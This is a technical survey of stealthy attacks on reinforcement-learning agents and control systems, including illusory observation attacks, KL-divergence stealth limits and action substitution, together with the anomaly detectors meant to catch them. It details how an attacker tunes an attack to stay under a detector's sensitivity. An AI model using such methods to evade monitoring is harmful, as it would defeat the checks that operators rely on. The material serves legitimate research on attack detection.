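Bai and colleagues limit how quickly the evidence of an attack grows. They consider detectors whose miss rate always stays below some fixed level. An attack is ε-stealthy if no such detector's false alarm rate can fall faster, in the long run, than e^(−εk), where k is the number of steps. The divergence per step, averaged over a long run, is then at most ε. The converse also holds if the observations are ergodic, meaning that averages over one long run match averages over many runs.

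Khazraei and Pajic limit the total evidence an attack gives a detector. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector can achieve α + β < 1 − ε at any time, where α and β are its false alarm and missed detection rates. A detector's detection rate therefore can't exceed its false alarm rate by more than ε, however long the attack lasts. A total divergence of at most log [1/(1 − ε²)] guarantees this, but an ε-stealthy attack can have a larger divergence.

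The two conditions differ most over long runs. An attack that adds 0.005 nats per step satisfies the definition of Bai and colleagues with ε = 0.005, but its total reaches 5 nats after 1,000 steps and 50 nats after 10,000. If the attack is the biased sensor, a defender who accepts a 1% false alarm rate detects it 80% of the time after 1,000 steps and 98% after 2,000. If an attack's total never exceeds 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality keeps its detection rate within about 7 percentage points of the false alarm rate, however long the attack runs. At a 1% false alarm rate, the exact bound is tighter and limits detection to about 3%.

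An attack can do real harm even under a permanent limit on the total divergence, as Khazraei and Pajic prove for systems that are unstable on their own and stable under control. In their attack, the false readings start slightly away from those of a clean run, and the gap then shrinks exponentially while the true state runs out of control. For example, if the gap starts at 0.06 standard deviations of the sensor noise and shrinks by a tenth at each reading, the divergence starts at 0.0018 nats and sums to only 0.0095 nats over an unlimited number of readings. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the dynamics and the true state and controls every sensor.

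The limit per step is still useful for measuring how much harm an attacker can do continuously. Bai and colleagues study an attacker who changes the commands to the plant. If the plant has one sensor, an attacker limited to 0.005 nats per step can raise the variance of the controller's prediction errors by at most 15%. A limit of 0.02 nats, four times as high, permits an increase of about 31%. With a limit of zero, the attacker can't increase it at all, because this attacker leaves the sensors alone and any harm of the kind they measure appears in the readings. An attacker who falsifies the readings can do harm even with a limit of zero.

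The difference between the definitions matters less over short attacks. The robot arm of the previous section makes 40 control steps in two seconds. At 0.005 nats per step, the total is only 0.2 nats. If the evidence comes from a biased sensor, the defender detects the attack 4.5% of the time at a 1% false alarm rate.

### An attack in two states

Franzmeyer and colleagues give a simple example in which each episode has one step. The system starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state, chooses one of two actions and receives a reward. The best action differs between the states. Without an attack, the expected return is 1. If a wrong action earns nothing, the returns in the example imply that the right action earns 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B.

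The most damaging attacker always reports the wrong state, so the agent always chooses the wrong action and its return falls to 0. But the agent now observes state A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, and a defender who counts the reports can notice the attack.

An undetectable attacker must keep the observation frequencies unchanged. This attacker always reports B when the true state is A, and reports A half the time when the true state is B, so it lies in two thirds of all episodes. The agent observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as before, and B with probability 2/3. The agent earns a reward only when the attacker truthfully reports B, which gives a return of 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. The attacker therefore gives up only a sixth of the possible damage by remaining undetectable.

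For the attacker who always lies, the divergence is

(1/3) ln [(1/3)/(2/3)] + (2/3) ln [(2/3)/(1/3)] = (1/3) ln 2 ≈ 0.231 nats.

Attackers can also choose something in between. The table shows what happens if they always lie in state A and vary how often they lie in state B.

| Lies in state B | Reports of state A | Agent's return | Divergence per episode (nats) | Largest excess of detections over false alarms |
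|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.133 | 0.009 | 6.7 points |
| 75% | 50% | 0.083 | 0.057 | 16.7 points |
| 100% | 67% | 0 | 0.231 | 33.3 points |

The first departures from perfect stealth add proportionally more damage than detectability. Moving from 50% to 75% adds half of the remaining damage but only a quarter of the maximum divergence.

These figures are for a single episode, but a defender who keeps records can combine many episodes. If the attacker always lies, the defender can count the reports of state A over 33 episodes and raise an alarm at 18 or more, which detects the attack 95% of the time with a false alarm rate just under 1%. Even an attacker who lies 60% of the time in state B accumulates 4.7 nats over 500 episodes. A limit on each episode therefore works like a limit on each step, and only the perfect attack stays hidden however many episodes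 the defender records.

The hand calculation doesn't match the published experiment. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that the divergence of their unconstrained attack levels off at about 0.11, without giving a unit. The calculated value, (1/3) ln 2, is 0.231 in nats, 0.333 in bits and 0.100 with base-10 logarithms, so a change of unit doesn't explain the difference. Half the value in nats is 0.116, which is close to the reported figure. The code may have averaged the two terms of the sum instead of adding them, as some software does by default, but this is a guess. Values of ε from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same logarithm and count the divergence over the same period.

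### The order of the two distributions

KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ. Franzmeyer and colleagues limit KL(P‖Q), which averages over clean trajectories, following earlier work on hiding messages in harmless data. The three groups of control theorists use KL(Q‖P), which averages over attacked trajectories. The order matters greatly for attacks that are rare and obvious, but not for a sensor with a constant bias or for the attacker in the example who always lies.

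Suppose an attacker can bias 1,000 sensor readings per run. If it biases every reading by 0.1 standard deviations, the KL divergence is 5 nats in either order, and the defender detects 80% of attacked runs at a 1% false alarm rate. If it instead picks 1% of runs at random and biases every reading in them by a full standard deviation, KL(Q‖P) is almost the same, at 4.9 nats, but KL(P‖Q) is only 0.01 nats. At the same false alarm rate, the defender now raises an alarm in only 2% of runs, because it detects almost every biased run but only 1% of runs are biased.

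The average divergence therefore does not show whether the evidence is spread across all runs or concentrated in a few, which matters to both attacker and defender. An attacker who fears an investigation may prefer weak evidence in every run to conclusive evidence in a few. The rare attack also satisfies the definition of Khazraei and Pajic with ε = 0.01, because no detector can beat random guessing by more than one percentage point in a single run. It fails their condition on the divergence by a wide margin, so that condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

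The opposite case can arise when an attacker simulates a sensor too well. Suppose the real sensor glitches recognisably in one run in 1,000, and the attacker's simulation never does. KL(P‖Q) is then infinite, because the glitch occurs in clean operation but never under attack, while KL(Q‖P) is 0.001 nats per run. The defender would need thousands of runs before the missing glitches became suspicious.

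When a defender combines many independent runs, the Chernoff-Stein lemma shows that KL(P‖Q) determines how fast the miss rate falls if the false alarm rate is fixed, and KL(Q‖P) determines how fast the false alarm rate falls if the miss rate is fixed. Most defenders fix the false alarm rate, so KL(P‖Q) is usually more relevant. For the rare attack above, KL(P‖Q) is 0.01 nats per run, which is consistent with the chance that the attacker hasn't yet struck after 300 runs, 0.99³⁰⁰ or about 5%. To bound the errors in a single run, the defender can use whichever order gives the smaller value, since both are valid.

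Another approach is to measure the evidence in each run separately. Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, base their detector on the log-likelihood ratio of a single path of prediction errors. They argue that this ratio is more informative than the common chi-squared detector because it uses the whole distribution of the path. In their model, the attacker sees the same corrupted observations as the agent, so it can calculate how much evidence the current run has produced.

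The average of this log-likelihood ratio over attacked runs is again KL(Q‖P), so the additional information is in how the ratio varies from run to run. After 1,000 readings from the sensor with a bias of 0.1, the ratio has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. It is below zero in roughly 6% of attacked runs, meaning that the readings in those runs fit clean operation better than the attack.

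### Short horizons

Patil and colleagues use the KL divergence throughout their paper, but warn that it may not be an appropriate measure when time is limited. The Chernoff-Stein lemma describes the error rate as the number of steps grows without limit. Over T steps, the exponent in the error rate is proportional to T, with a correction that grows as √T. This correction can be as large as the main term when T is small, but becomes negligible as T grows.

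The long-run rate can be misleading, as the biased sensor shows. Suppose the defender accepts a 5% miss rate. At 0.005 nats per reading, the long-run formula gives a false alarm rate of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, after 1,000 readings. The best test has a false alarm rate of 6.5%, nearly ten times as high. Even after 10,000 readings, the false alarm rate has fallen with an average exponent of 0.0038 per reading instead of 0.005.

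Patil and colleagues answer part of the objection themselves. The Pinsker and Bretagnolle-Huber inequalities hold for any number of steps, so a small divergence guarantees stealth over a short horizon too. How to compare attacks with larger divergences remains uncertain, since two attacks with a divergence of 5 nats each can have detection rates of 80% and 2%. Patil and colleagues leave finding a better measure to future work, and name detecting anomalies as fast as possible as an application that needs one.

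Zhou and Hu avoid the long-run approximation by calculating the log-likelihood ratio for a run of fixed length. Their formula applies to linear systems with Gaussian noise. For other systems, a defender who has a model of both clean and attacked operation can simulate many runs of the relevant length, calculate the log-likelihood ratio for each, and count how often it exceeds a threshold. This estimates both error rates of the best test directly, but only for the modeled attack.

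## How an attacker stays under a detectability limit

A detector that catches careless attackers may miss one who designs the attack to evade it. Researchers model this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker does as much damage as possible while keeping the evidence in the trajectory below a limit.

### Simulating a system that isn't there

Franzmeyer and colleagues build their perfect illusory attack without any optimisation. At the start of an episode, the attacker reads the true state s₀ and reports its mirror image, o₀ = 2c − s₀, where c is the centre of the distribution of starting states. From then on, the attacker simulates the system, as in a statistical-duplicate attack. Each new observation comes from the true transition rule p, applied to the previous false observation and the agent's latest action:

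oₖ ~ p(· | oₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁).

If the pole starts with a lean to the right, the attacker reports an equal lean to the left, so the agent's first pushes go the wrong way. The simulated pole recovers as a real one would, and the agent settles into small corrections while the real pole falls.

The divergence is zero at every step because real starting states lie symmetrically around c, so their mirror images have the same distribution, and each later observation follows from the previous one by the real system's rule. If the starting states weren't symmetric, the attacker could draw a fresh one at random, which would be just as undetectable but would sometimes be close to the true starting state.

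In these experiments, the attacker has to falsify the first observation. The standard versions of the benchmark tasks have random starting states but deterministic physics, so the first observation and the agent's actions determine everything that follows. If the attacker arrives after the first observation, any false report would contradict the physics. In a noisy system, the attacker could join later and use invented noise to move the simulation gradually away from reality.

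Zero divergence covers only the observations and actions, not when the episode ends. A CartPole episode ends when the real pole falls, which happens after about 30 steps under the perfect attack, while the reported pole should still be close to upright. In clean operation, an episode never ends that way, so anyone who notices the early end will know that something is wrong, but only after the pole has fallen.

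### Trading evidence for damage

The perfect attacker doesn't steer the real system anywhere in particular. An ε-illusory attacker keeps watching the true state and picks each observation to lower the agent's return. In the notation of the previous section, with P for clean trajectories and Q for attacked ones, the attacker looks for the policy ν that

minimises E[R] subject to KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε,

where R is the agent's return. Because ν can also use the agent's history, the reports can stay consistent with earlier ones.

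Franzmeyer and colleagues solve this by dual ascent, a standard method for constrained problems. It puts a price λ on evidence and alternates between two updates:

ν ← the policy that minimises E[R] + λ(KL(P‖Q) − ε)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(KL(P‖Q) − ε)),

where η is a step size. If the current attack exceeds the limit, the price rises and the next attack is more cautious. If the attack has room to spare, the price falls, and the attacker can afford more damage. The published equation has a minus sign before λ in the first update, which must be a misprint, since it would reward the attacker for leaving evidence.

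The divergence is hard to calculate. It equals the cross-entropy −E[log Q(τ)], averaged over clean trajectories τ, minus the entropy of P, which doesn't depend on the attack. Calculating Q(τ) requires averaging over every sequence of hidden true states that could have accompanied the trajectory. B is the probability that the attacker produces the trajectory's observations given one such sequence. The cross-entropy contains the logarithm of the average of B, but the estimator uses the average of log B, which needs only sampled sequences.

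By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the estimator overestimates both the cross-entropy and the divergence. Apart from sampling error, an attacker who keeps the estimated divergence below ε therefore also keeps the true divergence below ε.

This caution can weaken the attack. In the previous section's two-state example, the estimate is infinite for the perfect attack, because that attacker never reports state A truthfully and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The estimate reaches zero only for an attacker whose reports ignore the true state, and that attacker leaves the agent with a return of 0.44 instead of 0.17. Franzmeyer and colleagues used an exact calculation for this example.

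For the larger tasks, they simplified the measure further. At each step, they took the squared distance between the reported observation and the one the physics predicts from the previous report, and averaged it over the last 50 steps. If the system had Gaussian noise of variance σ², this measure would be proportional to the divergence, because a squared distance of d² would correspond to a divergence of d²/2σ². But the physics in these experiments is deterministic, so any mismatch makes the true divergence infinite, and the limit is on prediction error instead. A defender with an exact simulator could therefore in principle catch every learned attack that departs from the physics, though not the perfect attacks.

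### What the attacker must have

Together, the two attacks require a good deal of access:

- The observation channel, from the first step of the episode. The perfect attack has a budget as large as the largest normal observation.
- The true state, at the start for the perfect attack and at every step for the learned one.
- The transition function. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the attacker has it.
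- The agent's actions, as it takes them.
- For the learned attack, the ability to run the agent's policy during training. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights.
- For the learned attack, some knowledge of how sensitive the detector is, in order to set the limit.

The attacks require little computation. The learned attacks trained for four million steps, which took 10 hours for the two simpler tasks and 20 for the others on an old consumer graphics card. The state-adversarial attacks used for comparison took 6 and 12 hours.

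Training the agent to cope with such an attacker is much harder. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that, to the agent, the attacked environment is equivalent to a partially observed one whose hidden state includes the whole history, because the attacker may use any of it. Over an unlimited horizon, this state can take infinitely many values, which makes finding the agent's best policy intractable even if the agent knows exactly what the attacker does.

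### Detection rates on four tasks

The experiments used CartPole, Pendulum (a pendulum that a motor must hold upright), and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each result comes from five random seeds, with 200 episodes per seed. The agent used a learned detector, published by Haider and colleagues in 2023, that trains on clean episodes and gives each step an anomaly score. A CUSUM rule, which adds up evidence over time, turned the scores into alarms at the 3% false alarm rate mentioned earlier.

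The table shows the percentage of episodes that the detector flagged.

| Task | State-adversarial, budget 0.05 | State-adversarial, budget 0.2 | Illusory, budget 0.05 | Illusory, budget 0.2 | Perfect illusory | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 76.3 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| CartPole | 80.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Hopper | 87.4 | 95.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

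According to the main text, the detector caught the older attacks with a probability close to 100%, which is accurate for the larger budget. With the smaller budget, the detector missed up to a quarter of them. It flagged illusory attacks about as often as clean episodes, or less often.

Staying hidden reduced the damage, by an amount that varied widely. These are the agent's average returns with a budget of 0.2, or 1 for the perfect attack:

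| Task | No attack | State-adversarial | Illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | −980 | −1,205 |
| CartPole | 500 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 30.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 | 5.9 |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | −261 | 679 |

The learned illusory attack did nearly as much damage as the state-adversarial attack on CartPole, and between 66% and 71% as much on the other tasks. The perfect attack ranged from 96% as much damage on CartPole to only 16% on Hopper. The perfect attack doesn't aim for a low return, so its damage depends on how badly the agent does when it acts on a different state from the real one.

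The learned attacks had low detection rates partly because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the detectability limit in each task to the detector's measured sensitivity. The results therefore show how much damage an attacker can do after calibrating against this detector, but not how often the detector would miss an attacker who had to guess its sensitivity, or how well it would do after being retrained on such attacks. The detection rates for the perfect attack don't depend on this tuning.

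### A score that counts only undetected damage

Franzmeyer and colleagues combine damage and detection in one score. They measure how far each attack lowers the agent's return, scaled against the unattacked return and the return under the strongest attack, and set the attacker's gain to zero in every episode that the detector flags. This models a defender who switches to a backup in time to prevent the harm. They describe this assumption as a middle ground, since real responses to an alarm range from doing nothing to prosecuting the attacker.

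Adjusting for detection can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Pendulum with the smaller budget, the state-adversarial attack lowers the return by 608 points and the illusory attack by 335. The detector flags 76.3% of the state-adversarial episodes and none of the illusory ones. If flagged and unflagged episodes suffer equal damage, counting only the unflagged ones reduces the state-adversarial attack's damage to about 144 points and leaves the illusory attack's at 335.

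The score gives an alarm full credit however late it comes. On CartPole, where the state-adversarial attack ends the episode after about nine steps, an alarm on the last step counts as much as one on the first. The adjustment also ignores false alarms, although a defender who abandons 3% of clean episodes loses reward too. Both omissions favour the defender, so the adjusted scores of the older attacks are probably too low.

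### Ten people watching videos

In the human study, ten graduate-level student volunteers watched a clean introductory video of each system. They then watched 18 short videos of Pendulum and 24 of CartPole and answered whether the system in each was the same as in the introduction. The question didn't mention attacks.

| Videos | Pendulum, judged different | CartPole, judged different |
|---|---|---|
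| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Illusory | 37.0% | 27.7% |
| State-adversarial | 96.3% | 66.7% |
| Minimum-norm | – | 83.3% |

The students easily recognised the older attacks on Pendulum, where the videos ran for 100 frames. The CartPole videos ran for only ten, which left little time to notice anything. The illusory attack in the study was also trained with an extra penalty on the largest single change to an observation, so it differed slightly from the one used to test the detector.

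Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the students flagged illusory and clean videos equally often. They couldn't reject it at the 5% level, and concluded that the students couldn't tell the two apart. But a test can also fail to find a difference because the sample is too small.

A confidence interval shows how large a difference the study could have missed. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 54 judgements for each task, which fits nine participants with six videos each better than ten. On that count, the students flagged 37 of 108 clean videos and 35 of 108 illusory ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points fewer flags for illusory videos to 11 points more. Since several judgements came from each student, the true uncertainty may be greater. (The published standard deviations are no help here, because each one is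 exactly a third of the rate beside it.)

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 18 percentage points or more. To have the same chance of showing that people flag both kinds of video equally often, to within five points, researchers would need about 1,500 independent judgements of each kind. The data do support the weaker conclusion that the illusory attacks were much harder to see than the older ones.

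### Attacking the actions instead

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies an attacker who replaces the agent's actions. The attacker sees the state s and the agent's chosen action a, then sends the environment another action ā. The agent observes the next state correctly but never learns ā.

Evidence of the attack lies in how the state changes. Let P(s, a) be the distribution of the next state after action a, and P^φ(s, a) its distribution when the attacker follows the policy φ. Russo and Proutiere define the information rate as

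I = E[KL(P^φ(s, a) ‖ P(s, a))],

averaged over the states and actions that occur in the long run under attack. This rate determines how quickly the best detector can react. If false alarms may occur once in T steps on average, and T is large, detection takes at least about ln(T)/I steps. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps and a rate of 0.21 nats, for example, that comes to 44 steps.

With a rate of zero, every action has its usual effect, so this attacker can't do damage without leaving evidence.

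Minimising the agent's reward under a limit on I is difficult because the attacker's random choice between actions appears inside the divergence. Russo and Proutiere replace I with an upper bound, E[KL(P(s, ā) ‖ P(s, a))], which measures the evidence from each substituted action separately and averages the results. The bound is linear in how often the attacker makes each substitution, so the attacker can find the best policy by linear programming. The policy is stationary, meaning it doesn't change over time, and depends only on the current state and action.

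The attack is also randomised. If always making a very damaging substitution in some state would exceed the limit, the attacker can make it on only some visits to that state. A deterministic attacker must either always make the substitution there or never make it. In an experiment on managing a warehouse's stock, a deterministic attack with a penalty on evidence had a long-run rate of either about 0.56 or zero, depending on the size of the penalty.

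Like the estimator for illusory attacks, the bound overestimates how detectable an attack is, sometimes by a wide margin. Suppose the attacker's substitutions shift the next state up or down by 0.1 standard deviations of the natural noise, with equal probability. The bound is 0.005 nats per step, but the true rate is only about 0.000025 nats because the upward and downward shifts largely cancel in the mixture. An attacker who could optimise the true rate might therefore do more damage than these results suggest.

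In the warehouse experiment, Russo and Proutiere compared their attack with one that limits only how far each altered action may be from the original. At settings chosen so that both did similar damage, their attack took roughly three times as long to detect, even using a CUSUM detector built with advance knowledge of the attack. A related linear program finds the least detectable attack that pushes the reward below a chosen level. A defender could use this program to compare policies before deploying one.

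### Linear systems

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the attacker's problem has nearly explicit solutions. Russo and Proutiere consider an attacker who adds a disturbance to each command. The attacker minimises the evidence per step minus β times the squared size of the state, where β is the weight given to damage. They prove that a Gaussian disturbance whose mean depends on the state does better than any deterministic one.

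A single step shows why. Suppose the next state is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker wants to raise the state's average square by 10%. Shifting the mean does this with a KL divergence of 0.05 nats from the original distribution. Adding independent noise of variance 0.1 has the same effect with a divergence of 0.0023 nats, about a twentieth as much. Small amounts of extra noise are hard to detect because the system is already noisy.

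The solution exists only while β is below a critical value, which was about 0.373 in a two-dimensional example. As β approached that value, the attack brought the controlled system close to instability, and the evidence of the attack grew. Once the system becomes unstable, the attack is no longer stealthy.

Zhou and Hu give the attacker access to both the plant and the sensors. The attacker pushes the state by ρ and biases the sensor by τ, and minimises

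S − λD + ½∫ρᵀPρ dt,

where S is the expected log-likelihood evidence, D is the agent's cost, λ is the weight on damage, and P sets the price of pushing the state. With one sensor, the evidence is

S = ½ E∫ (HΔ + τ)²/σ² dt.

Here H is how strongly the sensor responds to the state, σ is the size of its noise, and Δ is how far the agent's estimate of the state lags behind that of an observer who knows about the attack. If the attacker sets the sensor bias τ to −HΔ, the bias cancels the visible effect of the push and the evidence is zero, so only the penalty on pushing limits the damage.

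In the simulations, the true state moved visibly off course as λ increased, while the agent's estimate hardly changed. The expected evidence grew by orders of magnitude but remained extremely small. Attacks made of random noise or a sine wave did less damage and left more evidence. An attacker who adapted the push to the observations did more damage than one who fixed it in advance. Both attackers fixed the sensor bias in advance, because a bias that reacted to the readings would alter the information the attacker relies on.

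Zhou and Hu also note that, in their model with constant dynamics, an attack on the sensor alone is always detectable if the attacker fixes it in advance. This is consistent with the perfect illusory attack, because there the attacker reads the true starting state and replaces every observation in response to the agent's actions, rather than adding a bias chosen beforehand.

Zhou and Hu also simulated repeated rounds in which the defender learns the full attack and redesigns the controller, and the attacker then recomputes the attack. Both the size of the attack and the agent's cost rose from round to round, so adapting to the last attack didn't stop the next one. The simulation favors the defender by assuming that it knows each attack in full once the attack is over. The results measure expected evidence rather than detection rates, and Zhou and Hu leave for future work any tests against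 a detector that has to estimate the attack.

### Smooth perturbations and trajectory limits

Later comparisons don't always preserve the condition that makes an illusory attack hard to detect. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack on DreamerV3, a world-model agent that acts on images, with five older attacks. One is labeled "Illusory", with a citation to Franzmeyer and colleagues. But the paper groups it with attacks that treat each frame separately, and gives every method the same limit of 24 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The description of the comparison mentions no limit on the divergence between trajectories, so the label most likely refers to a per-frame substitute for the original attack.

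The paper's own attack uses the agent's critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward. Before the attack, the attacker computes 600 perturbations that lower this prediction and extracts their 32 main directions. During the attack, the attacker adjusts only the strengths of these 32 patterns, instead of all 12,288 pixel values, and smooths the result over time.

| Attack | Reward lost, walking robot | Reward lost, Pong | Frame-to-frame change, walking robot |
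|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "Illusory" | 16.5% | 23.8% | 10.97 |
| CIVA | 26.1% | 85.7% | 0.65 |

Each figure is an average over five episodes. The comparison did not include a detector, so it doesn't show which attack is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues measure stealth by how little the perturbation changes between frames and how similar the altered image looks to the original. A fixed pattern added to every frame would score perfectly on the first measure, yet a defender could find it by averaging frames. The 32 patterns might even help the defender, who has the same critic and could compute similar patterns, then check whether incoming images contain more of them than clean images do.

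## Scoring each step for signs of attack

The best possible test compares how probable a trajectory is with and without the attack, but a defender rarely knows the attack. Practical detectors instead give each step an anomaly score, which rises as the step looks less like clean operation. Some scores are based on a single observation, while others compare it with a model's prediction or use a window of recent observations. A few measure how the policy reacts to the observation.

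Most of these scores come from research on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for conditions the agent didn't meet in training, such as a worn motor or a failing sensor. Faults don't adapt to the detector, so results on faults probably overstate how well a score would do against an attacker. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked or faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

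### One observation at a time

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation x lies from the average clean observation μ. It uses the covariance matrix Σ of the clean observations, and the score is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The covariance matrix accounts for readings that normally move together. Suppose two sensors have a correlation of 0.9. If both read two standard deviations high, the score is 4.2. If one reads two standard deviations high and the other reads two standard deviations low, the score is 80, although each reading on its own is no more unusual than in the first case.

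This distance assumes that clean observations form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Kernel density estimation works for clouds of any shape. It places a small bump of probability on every stored clean observation, adds up the bumps at the new observation, and takes the negative logarithm of the total as the score. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from the new observation to the closest stored ones. Both methods need much more data as the number of sensors grows, because the stored observations lie further apart.

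An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. After training on clean observations, it should reconstruct similar ones well and unusual ones badly, so the score is the squared difference between the observation and its reconstruction. Mittag and colleagues, whose benchmark compares several of these scores, warn that a flexible autoencoder can also accurately reconstruct observations unlike any in its training data.

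These scores need only a record of clean observations, but they can fail badly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) disturbed four simulated tasks partway through each episode, for example by making the robot heavier or adding a constant to its motor commands. On CartPole, a score based on a Gaussian density had an AUROC of 0.39 for severe disturbances and 0.27 for minor ones, so it usually rated clean steps as more anomalous than disturbed ones.

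Haider and colleagues trace this to the start of each episode, when the pole moves from its starting position to a stable one. The agent spends little time in this phase, so observations from it are rare in the clean data, and they score as more anomalous than any later ones. The agent also corrected for the disturbances well enough to keep the pole in familiar positions, so the observations still looked normal after the physics had changed.

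Scores for single observations are more useful once an attack has tipped the pole into a position it rarely reaches in clean operation. A detector that checks only the pole's motion may then miss the attack, because the pole still moves as physics predicts.

### Genuine observations at the wrong time

Suppose an attacker delays each observation of the pole by three steps. Every observation is still genuine, and over a long run the delayed observations have the same distribution as current ones. Any score computed from a single observation, such as a distance, density or reconstruction error, therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, however much clean data the defender has.

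Consecutive delayed observations are also consistent with each other, because the sensors recorded them one after the other. The only mismatch is between the observations and the actions. If the agent pushes the cart left now, the delayed readings show the effect of its push from three steps ago, which may have been to the right.

A score that includes the actions can detect this mismatch, but only when the two actions differ. If the current action matches the one from three steps ago half the time, half of the delayed steps look exactly like clean ones. Even a perfect model of the pole's motion then can't achieve an AUROC above 0.75 when scoring steps one at a time.

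In the delayed-observation test by Mittag and colleagues, mentioned earlier, the best of eight scores had an AUROC of 0.697. It came from a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A score based on statistics of recent observations reached 0.533. The test used recorded runs. Detection might be easier with a live agent, because it would make mistakes by acting on old information.

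### Errors of a learned dynamics model

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the anomaly score measures how far the observed state is from the prediction. In real systems, the prediction is uncertain because the system is noisy and the model was trained on limited data. Haider and colleagues designed their score to account for both sources of uncertainty.

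They trained five neural networks on episodes of clean operation, each on a different random sample of the data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every part of the next state. The variance represents the system's noise, and differences between the networks represent what the data left uncertain. At each step, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in total, and calculates the error of each one:

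d(ŝ, s) = (1/m) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²,

where ŝ is the sampled state, s the observed state, and m the number of values in the state. The anomaly score is the smallest of the 1,000 errors, so one good prediction is enough for a step to count as normal.

Suppose the angle is the only reading, and all five networks predict that the pole will lean 1.0 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. If the sensor reports 1.05 degrees, one of the samples will almost certainly be within a thousandth of a degree of that reading, and the score is practically zero. If the sensor reports 1.5 degrees, the closest sample is at about 1.3 degrees, and the score is about 0.03.

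The table shows how well several scores detect severe disturbances, measured by AUROC. HalfCheetah is the running robot from earlier sections, Pusher is a robot arm that pushes an object, and Reacher is a robot arm that reaches for a target.

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density of the state | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours, state only | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
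| Nearest neighbours, with action and next state | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Dynamics-model error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The dynamics model had its largest lead on CartPole, where the disturbance made the pole respond abnormally to each push, but the agent still kept it in familiar positions.

Haider and colleagues also tried using the variance of the 1,000 samples as the score. Its AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.74, and they suspect that the networks often make the same confident mistake in unfamiliar states. This score also doesn't use the state that the sensors report next, so it can show that the agent is somewhere unfamiliar but not that a reading is false.

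For minor disturbances, which changed the physics or the actions by about 1%, the dynamics-model error had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.58, which is close to chance. Haider and colleagues consider these misses acceptable because the disturbances hardly affected the agent's reward. This reasoning works for faults but not for attacks, because attackers look for small changes that do damage, as in the CartPole attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues.

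#### Losing the direction of the error

Squaring the error discards its sign, which makes a small, steady bias much harder to detect. For the biased sensor from earlier sections, a defender needs about 1,580 readings when adding up the signed errors, but about 315,000 for the same reliability when using only the size of each error. This is because errors in both directions then count equally, and the bias makes large errors only slightly more common.

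This may partly explain why slow sensor drift was the hardest sensor fault for Haider and colleagues' detector. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 for random sensor noise on all seven tasks in an existing benchmark, but for drift it was 0.57 on CartPole and 0.65 on HalfCheetah. A defender who expects a steady bias should store each sensor's signed error as well as the combined score.

#### Predicting further ahead

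That benchmark comes from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), which tried predicting further ahead. Its networks predict an observation from observations up to Δ steps earlier, feeding each prediction back in to produce the next. The score is the average absolute difference between the actual observation and 40 predicted ones. Over a longer horizon, a small error in the readings has more time to grow into a visible difference.

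Horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps did about equally well when averaged over all fault types, but longer horizons helped with sensor drift. Danesh and Fern state that a horizon of Δ steps delays detection by at least Δ steps. This seems too pessimistic, because a detector can compare the current observation with a prediction it stored Δ steps ago. A large error should therefore show up at once, and only a small one needs time to grow.

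*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) instead uses autoencoders as the prediction model, reconstructing the next state given the current state and action. It then applies conformal prediction, which judges a new error by its rank among the errors on held-out clean data. According to *DEEDEE* (2025), this gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the form of the data's distribution, but the method remains sensitive to flaws in the model and its reconstructions.

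### Averaging over twenty steps

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) score a short sequence of steps instead of a single one. Their original idea was to compare a model that predicts the next state with one that works backwards to the previous state. The backward model added nothing measurable, so they recommend using only the forward model.

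The simpler version has three stages:

uₜ = −log q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

zₜ = |uₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Sₜ = average of the last 20 values of z.

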